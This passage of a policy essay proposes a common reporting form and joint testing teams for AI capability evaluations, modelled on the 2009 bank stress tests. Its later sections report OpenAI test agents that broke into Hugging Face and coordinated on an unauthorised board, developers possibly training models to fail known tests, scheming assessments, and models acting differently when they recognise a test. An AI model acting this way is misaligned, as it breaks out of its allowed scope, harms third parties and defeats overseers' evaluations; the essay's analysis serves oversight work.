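Developers use such results to assign risk levels, but one developer's levels do not match another's. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, and assigns them separately for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Broadly, a model is High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open new ones. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cyberattacks, while METR thought Sol was below Critical for self-improvement.

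Anthropic's numbered AI Safety Levels (ASL) describe the protections a model needs as it becomes more capable. Zvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Anthropic kept that model at ASL-3 in late 2025 after a difficult decision, and expected to treat later models as ASL-4 for autonomy. Anthropic's policy at the time, which it has since rewritten, had no formal threshold for cyberattacks, so it had no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical cyber level. A reader told that one model is "Critical" and another is "ASL-3" cannot tell which is more dangerous, or even whether the two companies were worried about the same thing.

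### Why bank losses were easier to compare

In 2009 the supervisors could add a bank's credit card losses to its mortgage losses and subtract the total from its capital, because all three were in dollars. Loss rates are percentages, but each is a percentage of a known number of dollars, so it can be converted to a dollar loss. Nobody can add a score on ExploitBench to a score on FrontierMath in this way, because the percentage of tasks solved depends on which tasks the test's designers chose.

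Accounting rules left some disputes unresolved, such as how to value mortgage bonds. But both ways of valuing those bonds produced a dollar figure, and examiners who knew a bank's holdings could calculate either one.

Supervisors also had decades of records on loan losses, but no similar record links an AI model's test scores to the harm that people later did with it. American Action Forum's *The Evolution of Bank Stress Testing* observes that bank stress tests rely on models built from data and struggle with dangers that have little precedent, including cyber events. Most of the dangers that AI developers test for also have little precedent.

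### Combining many benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, tries to use statistics to make up for the lack of a common unit. Its Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks to place models from many developers on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) describes the method, which comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams.

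The method gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. It then assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 140 should score 50 percent, one with 150 should score 73 percent, and one with 130 should score 27 percent. A benchmark with a steeper slope separates models of similar capability more sharply.

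Epoch has only the scores, so it uses a computer to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together fit them best. This lets it compare models that never took the same test. If models A and B both took one test, and B and C both took another, A and C can be compared through B. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Using the index, Epoch found that the best models improved nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before.

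The index cannot correct errors in the scores it uses. If ARC-AGI-3 had the difficulty and slope in the example and were the only benchmark, Astra's score of 62.7 percent would imply a capability of about 145, and its score of 99.9 percent would imply about 209. Using many benchmarks reduces the effect of such an error, but it would not remove a bias that affected one developer's scores on most of them. The example also shows why a benchmark is of little use near its ceiling, where a difference of a few tasks can imply a very large difference in ability.

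Anyone who ranks models by a single number also assumes that models improve at everything together. Epoch's own analysis of benchmark scores found this largely true, but it also found a second pattern, in which Claude models were relatively strong at long computer tasks and weaker at mathematics and images. Two models with equal index scores could therefore differ in the ability a safety regulator cares about.

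Artificial Analysis runs its own tests on models from different developers, which avoids some of the differences in method. *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* lists ten tests in version 4.3 of the company's Intelligence Index, covering office work, coding, science and factual knowledge. TNW reports that on an earlier version Astra scored 61, the same as Sol and five points behind Fable 5.1, despite its large gain on ARC-AGI-3. Astra had improved at some tasks and got worse at others. The index's average helps customers choose a model for general work, but it could hide a sharp rise in one dangerous ability.

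### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's released models and published the results that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some outer safeguards to keep them from interfering with the tests.

The tests mostly concerned behaviour rather than capability. Anthropic tested whether models flattered users, helped with misuse or undermined oversight. It found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with harmful requests more readily than the Claude models did, while o3 behaved as well as the Claude models or better. OpenAI found that the Claude models followed system instructions well but refused up to 70 percent of questions in a test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of these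 questions and made more mistakes.

That last result shows what a second tester can add, since a count of wrong answers alone would not have shown how often Claude declined to answer. But OpenAI warned against treating the results as exact comparisons, because each company knew its own models better and had different access to its rival's. Only two developers took part, they chose the tests themselves, and no outside body combined their findings into one set of figures.

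### Joint tests by government institutes

Governments have set up institutes to test AI models, and in November 2024 those of nine countries and the European Union formed an international network. Its early joint exercises focused on testing methods. In a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1, several institutes ran the same kinds of test to see whether their results agreed. A later exercise tested the safety of two models in ten languages. Another, published in July 2025, tested AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It covered leaks of private information, fraud and cyberattacks.

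These exercises addressed the right problem, because institutes that get different results from the same model cannot compare different models. But the participants were not trying to rank developers, and they tested only a few models, most of which were not the most capable of their time.

The American and British institutes came closer to a comparison in December 2024, when they tested OpenAI's o1 before its release alongside earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic. On forty public hacking challenges, the American institute found that o1 solved 45 percent and the best of the other models 35 percent. The British institute used a different set of challenges, some of them private. On its apprentice-level challenges, o1 solved 36 percent and the best of the other models 46 percent. Whether o1 outperformed the other models therefore depended on which institute's challenges it was given.

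## A common reporting form for AI capability assessments

If the American and British institutes had filled in a common form for o1, with the tasks and test conditions fixed in advance, readers could have compared their results. The form the Federal Reserve sent to banks in 2009 could serve as a template, since most of its parts have a rough counterpart for AI.

### Translating the 2009 form

| 2009 form | AI form | Main difference |
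|---|---|---|
| More adverse scenario | Threat scenario: who attacks, with what skill, money and access | A recession hits every bank at once, while an attacker can pick one model |
| Balance sheet on 31 December 2008 | One identified version of a model | A model can change within weeks |
| Twelve types of loan | Areas of ability, such as cyberattacks | The areas share no unit |
| Indicative loss rates | Reference results on an older model | They measure a known model and do not predict a new one |
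| One copy for each scenario | One copy with safeguards on, one with them off | Both copies describe the same threat |
| Note on risks missing from the form | List of dangers the tests do not cover | Little; both depend on the firm's candour |

A threat scenario has to describe the attacker precisely enough for two developers to run equivalent tests. For biological weapons, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, give the example of a small group with about $15,000 and at most an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. The group is trying to make one of the agents that the US government controls most strictly.

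The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act, describes a much stronger attacker. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that covers the most advanced models. The attacker is roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They have their own attack infrastructure but start with no access to the target. The Code uses this definition for the thieves and saboteurs that developers must protect their models against, but the definition would also work as a test scenario.

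The scenario should determine the computing budget too. AI companies usually charge by the token, a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes. If a million tokens cost $10, an attempt that uses 100 million costs $1,000. An attacker with $15,000 could afford fifteen attempts, and one with €1 million could afford about a thousand. Ten test attempts would be a poor guide to the second attacker's chances of success.

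In 2009 the Federal Reserve encouraged banks to adapt the common scenario to their own business, because mortgage losses depend on local house prices. An AI form could similarly allow the scenario to vary with how a developer releases its model. If anyone can download the model, the scenario should assume the attacker has removed its safeguards.

In an AI capability assessment, a fixed model version takes the place of the bank stress tests' balance date. Developers often keep training a model after the first tests, so its name alone does not identify the version they tested. If they release a different version, they should also estimate how much more capable it is than the tested one.

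In place of loan types, the form could use the Code's four areas of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each area is too broad for a single line, as all mortgages would have been in the stress tests. Cyberattacks, for example, need at least two lines, because a model may be good at finding a flaw in one program but poor at carrying an attack through a whole network.

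Reference results, unlike indicative loss rates, would check a developer's testing method. Suppose the body running the exercise finds that an older public model completes 40 to 50 percent of a set of tasks. Each developer then repeats the test on that same model. A developer that gets only 25 percent probably has a weak harness or poor prompts, and should fix them or explain the gap before anyone relies on its score for a new model. As in 2009, when banks had to justify low loss rates, the burden of proof would fall on the firm with the more reassuring figure, which for a developer is a low score on a dangerous ability.

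Under the Code, a developer can skip outside testing of a new model if it scores no higher than an earlier model already judged acceptable and nothing else about it materially raises the risk. But developers can compare against different earlier models, so the rule does not give them a common reference point.

The Code improves on the 2009 catch-all note by requiring developers to search for risks beyond the four listed areas and to include open-ended testing. A developer can still miss a danger, but it can no longer leave the line blank without having searched.

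### Why the results do not add up

The Federal Reserve could publish a total loss for all nineteen banks because every line of its forms was in dollars. An AI capability form has no common unit, so anyone who wanted a total would have to weight each line.

Suppose model A scores 80 percent on a cyberattack test and 20 percent on a biology test, while model B scores 40 and 50 percent. With equal weights, A averages 50 and B averages 45. If biology counts twice as much, A averages 40 and B about 47, so the choice of weights determines which model looks more dangerous.

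Adding scores across developers fails for another reason. Two banks that each lose $10 billion have lost $20 billion together, but two models that each complete an attack 30 percent of the time do not give an attacker a 60 percent chance of success. An attacker mainly cares about the best model available. For each area, the highest score and the number of models close to it would be more useful than a total.

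A bank's revenue offsets its losses dollar for dollar, but safeguards can't be subtracted from a model's capabilities in the same way. If a model completes 60 percent of attacks and its safeguards block 90 percent of harmful requests, the difference between the two figures is meaningless. The effect of the safeguards depends on which requests get through and how often an attacker can try again.

Money could in principle be the missing unit. The Code lets developers express a risk as a range of probabilities multiplied by a range of damage in euros, and expected damage could be added up like loan losses. But if a developer puts the chance of an attack at 1 to 10 percent and the damage at €1 billion to €10 billion, the expected damage is anywhere from €10 million to €1 billion. Without a long record of similar attacks, nobody could narrow that range much. The Code also accepts ratings such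 as "moderate", which cannot be added together.

### What existing rules require

STREAM (a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues drew it up with comments from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. The criteria fall into six groups: the threat, the construction and grading of the test, elicitation, the model's results, the comparison with people, and the interpretation. A report earns one point for meeting a criterion and half a point for partly meeting it. No single test has to meet all 28, since some apply only if the developer compared the model with people and others only if it did not.

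One criterion concerns what a score can show. In the standard's example, the developer states before the test that a score below 60 percent would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill at solving laboratory problems. A higher score would be only weak evidence that it has the skill, because answering multiple-choice questions is easier than helping in a real laboratory. Setting the threshold in advance prevents the developer from choosing it to suit the result.

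STREAM also makes changes to a test easier to notice. When testing its o3 model, for example, OpenAI changed a multiple-choice biology benchmark to require open-ended answers. This made the test harder and more realistic, but a reader who knew only the benchmark's name would have unknowingly compared scores from two different tests.

The standard is deliberately limited to the quality of reporting. A developer can earn full marks for clearly describing a bad test, and two developers can both earn full marks for tests that can't be compared. The 2009 form specified what to measure as well as what to explain.

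*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies STREAM to three developers' reports from spring 2025. Each report included useful details that the others lacked, but all three were weak on sample test questions and elicitation conditions. The developers wrote these reports before STREAM was published, so the study provides a baseline for measuring progress rather than a judgment of compliance.

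The EU's Code and California's law on frontier AI, known as SB 53, cover more kinds of risk. The table compares them with STREAM.

| Item | STREAM | EU Code | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Type of attacker, method and the ability of concern | Scenarios that each developer writes | Assessment under the developer's own framework |
| Model version | Exact version tested | Versions in use and how they differ | Release date |
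| Test method | Tasks, grading, elicitation and number of runs | Tasks, scoring and elicitation | No separate item |
| Comparisons | People, or a reason for leaving them out | People where applicable, model versions and test settings | No separate item |
| Examples | At least one question and answer | At least five random samples from each relevant test | No separate item |
| Outside testers | Confirmation of any sensitive details withheld | Their reports, or a reason for having none | Extent of their involvement |
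| Main reader | The public | The EU's AI Office | The public |

The EU report is the closest of the three to a bank's submission. The AI Office normally receives it by the time the model goes on sale, with no redactions except those required by national security law. The report must include every test result relevant to understanding the model's serious risks. It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full ability. This elicitation must at least match what the attackers in the scenario could achieve. The public gets only a summary, and only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

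But each developer writes its own scenarios, chooses its own tests and sets its own risk levels, so the AI Office may be unable to rank two companies' models even when both reports are thorough. The Code is also optional. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act.

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares leading companies' voluntary commitments and practices with the Code's third draft. The comparison helps readers judge how much of the Code was new to the industry, but a company that promises to do something may still leave it out of a particular model's report.

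California requires less detail. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), developers must report items such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also report their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Another law firm, ZwillGen, notes that a system card can satisfy these duties and that developers may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details. A developer could meet every requirement without disclosing how many attempts its model had at each task.

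California also collects information about models that developers use only internally. According to a bill analysis for the California Legislature, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments for these models, normally every three months. The public does not see these summaries. New York's RAISE Act, passed in 2025, likewise requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

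### A worked example: one attack, ten attempts

The UK's AI Security Institute has a test called The Last Ones that suits the cyberattack line of such a form. It simulates an attack on a company's network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the task as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. The model has to explore the network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and finally copy data from a protected database.

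The AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on it in April 2026 and a newer version of the same model in May. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first results, and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the second. The form below is an illustration. Neither the institute nor Anthropic has filled in or endorsed it.

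| Illustrative form | April 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Cyberattacks: whole network | Cyberattacks: whole network |
| Attacker | Already inside the network; skill and money blank | Already inside the network; skill and money blank |
| Target | Small company network with no active defenders | Same |
| Model version | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version |
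| Safeguards during the test | Blank | Blank |
| Time a human expert would need | About 20 hours (estimate) | Same |
| Budget for each attempt | Up to 100 million tokens | Up to 100 million tokens |
| Complete attacks | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Success rate, with 95% interval | 30% (11–60%) | 60% (31–83%) |
| Average progress | 22 of 32 steps | In a chart only |
| Another model for comparison | Claude Opus 4.6: average of 16 steps | GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 complete attacks |
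| Not covered | Defended networks; avoiding detection | Same |

The blanks on the form show what the institute's two posts leave out. The posts do not specify whether Anthropic's safeguards were active, so a reader cannot tell whether the results belong on the copy of the form for safeguards on or the one for safeguards off. They also do not give the two versions identifying names or dates, which would matter if a third version appeared.

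The intervals show how much the success rates could be off by chance. They use a method named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, which works better for small samples than the usual formula. If a model succeeds in a share p of n attempts, the 95 percent interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For three successes in ten, p is 0.3 and n is 10. The interval is centred at about 0.36 with a margin of about 0.25, so it runs from 11 to 60 percent. For six successes in ten, it runs from 31 to 83 percent.

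The two intervals overlap widely, so these ten attempts with each version do not establish that the newer one is better at this task. Dealing the nine successes and eleven failures at random into two groups of ten would produce a difference of three or more successes about 37 percent of the time. Reliably detecting a real difference between success rates of 30 and 60 percent would take about forty attempts with each version.

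The institute had reason to conclude that the newer version was stronger, because it also completed a second simulated network, called Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before. It did so in three of ten attempts. The move from three successes to six would have been weak support by itself. GPT-5.5's three successes also do not settle whether it is weaker than the newer Mythos.

Ten attempts are enough to show that both versions can complete the whole attack, which is more important. One genuine success would have been enough. An attacker who can easily retry does not need a high success rate. Even at 11 percent, the bottom of the April range, ten independent attempts would give about a two-thirds chance of at least one success.

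Failure is much harder to interpret than success. If a model fails all ten attempts, the 95 percent interval for its success rate still runs from 0 to 28 percent. A model that succeeds one time in ten would fail ten times in a row about 35 percent of the time. The form should always include the number of attempts, because readers can't see this uncertainty from "not capable" alone.

The intervals also cover only chance variation between attempts on one simulated network, The Last Ones. They do not measure how the model would perform against other networks, and more attempts on the same network would not change that. The AI Security Institute cautions that the simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but did not conclude that it could break into well-defended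 ones.

### How quickly a form would age

A fixed reporting form could become outdated before developers have learned to fill it in, because models can quickly master the tests it covers. No model could complete the institute's expert-level hacking challenges before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 percent of the time. The institute estimated that each of the six longest tasks in another set would take an expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so those tasks can no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

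Holding test conditions constant is the easiest way to keep old and new results comparable, but it can hide what the newest models can do. The AI Security Institute limits each of those tasks to 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates the models' ability. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate the length of task they can handle. A form could have two lines for each test, one with a small fixed token budget for comparing models and one with the budget that the attacker in the scenario could afford.

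Developers might also train to the test, which could distort the results in either direction. If the answers end up in a model's training data, its score will be too high and may cause a false alarm. If a developer trains a model to refuse or fail the known questions, its score will be too low while much of the ability remains. A score that is too low is more dangerous, and a company that wants permission to release a model has more reason to produce one.

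Held-back tasks, which developers do not see before the test, make both harder. These tasks lose their value if a developer records them during the test, so the Code requires developers to get permission before training on material from outside evaluators' tests of released models. However, the public cannot check secret tasks for mistakes. STREAM lets a developer withhold sensitive details if an independent body, such as a government institute, sees them and confirms this in the report. The same arrangement could work for held-back tasks.

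Keeping tasks secret does not stop them from becoming too easy, so the form would also need regular revision. The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter proposed reviewing it on a regular schedule, such as every two years, with emergency changes in rare cases. That may be often enough for the form's headings but not for its tasks. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that continued for two years, the length would increase about 34-fold. The institute does not treat the trend as a forecast, and its two newest results were above the trend.

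It would be better to keep the headings for about two years and replace some of the tasks every six months, which is also how often the Code generally requires updated reports on a developer's most capable models. Each time, testers would run the old and new tasks on the same models. If a model scored 90 percent on the old tasks and 40 percent on the new ones, readers would know that the lower score reflected harder tasks rather than a loss of ability. This costs more than a fixed test, but the experience of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's regulator shows the danger of leaving an official test unchanged while the risks change.

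The rule for who must fill in the form can also become outdated. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in its strictest category if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Code's drafters expected their chapter to apply to about 5 to 15 developers, a group small enough for one body to compare closely. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, most of them far less capable than the leading models, and urged the European Commission to raise it or consider capability.

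## Joint testing teams at AI developers

The agencies that checked the banks' forms in 2009 had a legal right to see the underlying records, and some of their examiners already worked inside the largest banks. A team checking a capability form would need similar access to a developer's models, test logs and staff. So far, the testers with the most access have it only because a developer allows it. The EU's AI Office can demand access, but its enforcement powers date only from August 2026.

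### Four bodies that could do the work

In the United States, the obvious candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it models with reduced safeguards or none. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, OpenAI and Anthropic also have testing agreements with CAISI, but all the agreements are voluntary and CAISI has no permanent legal standing.

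The centre has since lost influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments in June. The centre also seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos days before the government blocked the model, but to have had little influence on the decision. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News on 8 November, gave the office's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The office has $10 million a year and no permanent head. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

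The UK's AI Security Institute cannot compel developers either. It has more than three times the American centre's staff and almost six times its funding by Transformer's count, or about eight times by the Associated Press's. It also seems to get more out of its access: Transformer notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, in reports on their 2026 models, credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with none.

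The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has the legal powers the other two lack. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, and if those are not enough, or if it is investigating a serious risk, it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For these tests it can require access through the developer's programming interface or to the source code. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

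These powers come closest to those of the 2009 supervisors, but the Act does not require the AI Office to test all the leading developers at once. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the Code of Practice calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access without defining it, while evaluators often get limited access to models, little information and little time.

METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, has no legal powers but has seen more of one developer's internal work than most outsiders. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it free use of their models.

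| | US centre | UK institute | EU AI Office | METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | None | None of its own | Can demand documents and test models; the Commission can order changes and fines | None |
| Access to models | Unreleased models, by agreement | Unreleased models, by agreement | Models on the EU market, on demand | Unreleased models, by agreement |
| Access to records | Whatever developers agree to share | Whatever developers agree to share | Documents, on demand | Internal data and interviews at Anthropic; less at OpenAI |
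| Resources | $10 million a year | Six to eight times the US budget | Commission staff and experts it appoints | Six people inside Anthropic |
| Weak point in its independence | Closeness to the White House | Needs developers' goodwill | Belongs to a body that also promotes European AI | Developers choose whom to admit |

### Audit laws and a voluntary accord

American states have started to legislate for outside checks. Illinois will require audits from 2028, which gives auditors time to recruit and agree on methods, but models may change a great deal before then. The British institute estimated in February 2026 that models' hacking ability was doubling every 4.7 months. If that continued, models at the start of 2028 could complete hacking tasks about eight times as long as those models could complete in November 2026. California has opted for a register of auditors, which makes them easier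 to identify and hold to account, but a registered auditor still needs a developer's consent, or a separate legal duty on the developer, to get access.

A requirement to be audited is also weaker if the company picks and pays its own auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still rest entirely on tests by developers or vendors they select. It proposes an independent clearinghouse to accredit evaluators and fund their work. The 2009 supervisors avoided this problem because banks could not seek out a more lenient review team.

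The only federal arrangement is the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed. They promised to monitor their systems and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and by early November the administration had not said how it would check compliance.

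A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over records, but usually long after the event and only about the matters in dispute. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic compares these evaluators to the examiners that regulators station in large banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

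Anthropic went further than OpenAI. On 15 October, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR staff had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can redact information in narrow categories, and METR may dispute the redactions in public. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, still need the company's approval to publish.

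Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He thought the comparison with bank examiners worked against Anthropic, since large banks get whole teams of examiners and have processes that have been examined for decades. The small headcount is less of a problem than Krell suggests, because the 2009 review had only about eight people per bank. But those eight could draw on resident examiners who knew the bank, years of standard reports and models that other teams had built, while METR's people have to work out what to ask for as they go.

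Anthropic's choice of first embedded evaluator is harder to defend. It picked Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

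OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access", but the four pilots the company announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* offer much less. They mostly concern alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) rather than capability.

| Assessor | Subject | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Can publish what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it formally or Apollo can establish it independently |
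| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards success | Covers one training run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Cannot publish results on models OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The two pilots differ in their terms as well as their subjects. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot from early December and states that the access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends. If OpenAI refuses a request for more access, Transluce can report the refusal, and an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's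 board will receive the full, unredacted findings.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to interview employees, whom OpenAI must first approve. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also carried OpenAI's reply that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that the company expects to deepen the arrangements. Von Arx's main criticism seems right, because evaluators, like Dugan's on-site examiners, need to hear about risks that no form lists, and they are more likely to hear about them from people the company did not select.

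thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. None of the pilots examines the same question at two developers either, which a horizontal review would require. METR works at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but on a different task at each.

### What METR could see after the Hugging Face attack

METR's inquiry in August 2026 shows how much a short visit can achieve. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR researchers and one from another non-profit, Redwood Research, visited OpenAI to find out what the agents had done and why. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers first had two days on site, and that two more invitations brought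 the total to six.

They found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents mostly seemed to want to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. This is a substantial result for such a small team, and it came from records that no outsider could have obtained without OpenAI's consent.

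The main weakness was lack of time. To read all 70,000 items in six days, the three researchers would each have had to read about eight a minute for eight hours a day. They therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

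The securities team of 2009 could use a computer to review much of its data because the banks' holdings were in a common format, but agents' messages are free text. A joint team that uses AI assistants to read these messages could measure how far to trust them by checking a random sample of their judgements by hand. If people check 300 judgements and find no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 1 percent. If they find 30, it is around 10 percent, and the team should not rely on any single judgement on an important question.

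### Three estimates of one ability

The supervisors' three estimates of a loan loss have fairly direct counterparts in testing an AI model: the developer's result, the result of the joint team's own test run, and an outside forecast based on the trend in earlier models.

Suppose a developer reports that its new model completes 20 percent of a set of simulated network attacks. The joint team runs the same tasks with its own harness and gets 45 percent, which is within the 40 to 60 percent range the trend predicts. The developer's figure is well below that range, so the team repeats the test with the developer's harness. If the score drops to 20 percent, the harness explains the gap. If it stays at 45 percent, the developer may have tested an earlier version of the model or allowed fewer attempts.

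For a dangerous ability, the team should normally record the higher of the two test scores, provided that the successes were genuine, just as the Federal Reserve took the lower revenue estimate in 2009. This rule slightly overstates the ability. If the true success rate is 50 percent and each side makes 40 attempts, the higher score will be about 4.5 points too high on average. That small error is worth accepting because the rule removes the reward for weak testing.

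The forecast is most useful when the developer and the team agree. If both get 20 percent where the trend predicts at least 40, the model may be weaker than expected, but it may also be holding back, or both harnesses may be poor. The gap justifies further testing but not overruling the result, since a trend in past models cannot account for a new training method that improves one ability but not another.

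METR's work at Anthropic is the nearest thing so far to a real example, although it measured the speed of progress rather than one dangerous ability. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than before October 2025, and how much of the change was due to AI. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 28 person-weeks, roughly half of what eight supervisors would have spent on one bank from early March to late April 2009.

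| Estimate | Rate of improvement compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's published figure | 1.7 times |
| METR, using Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9 times (95 percent range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, possibly 1.3 or 3 |

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR explained the first gap by saying that it also had scores for models Anthropic had not released. Nobody could have found that difference by rechecking Anthropic's arithmetic from outside. The 1.4 is harder to interpret. METR said that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

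The estimates share a weakness with those of 2009, since METR's main figure uses Anthropic's index and data. If the index exaggerates progress on tasks that are easy to check, as METR thinks possible, both companies' figures will be too high. Anthropic employees had estimated in informal polls that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. This was the most dramatic number available, but METR treated it as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain can't be taken as the company's.

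Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. The public and private statements are both accurate, but a reader of the public one would probably have imagined a figure well short of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

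### Models that recognise a test

A model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This problem does not arise with loans, which do not default less often because an examiner is looking at them. Apollo Research, working with OpenAI, found that awareness of testing and oversight affects what models do. Measured rates of evaluation awareness vary widely between models and tests, and counting how often a model mentions its suspicion misses any suspicion it does not write down.

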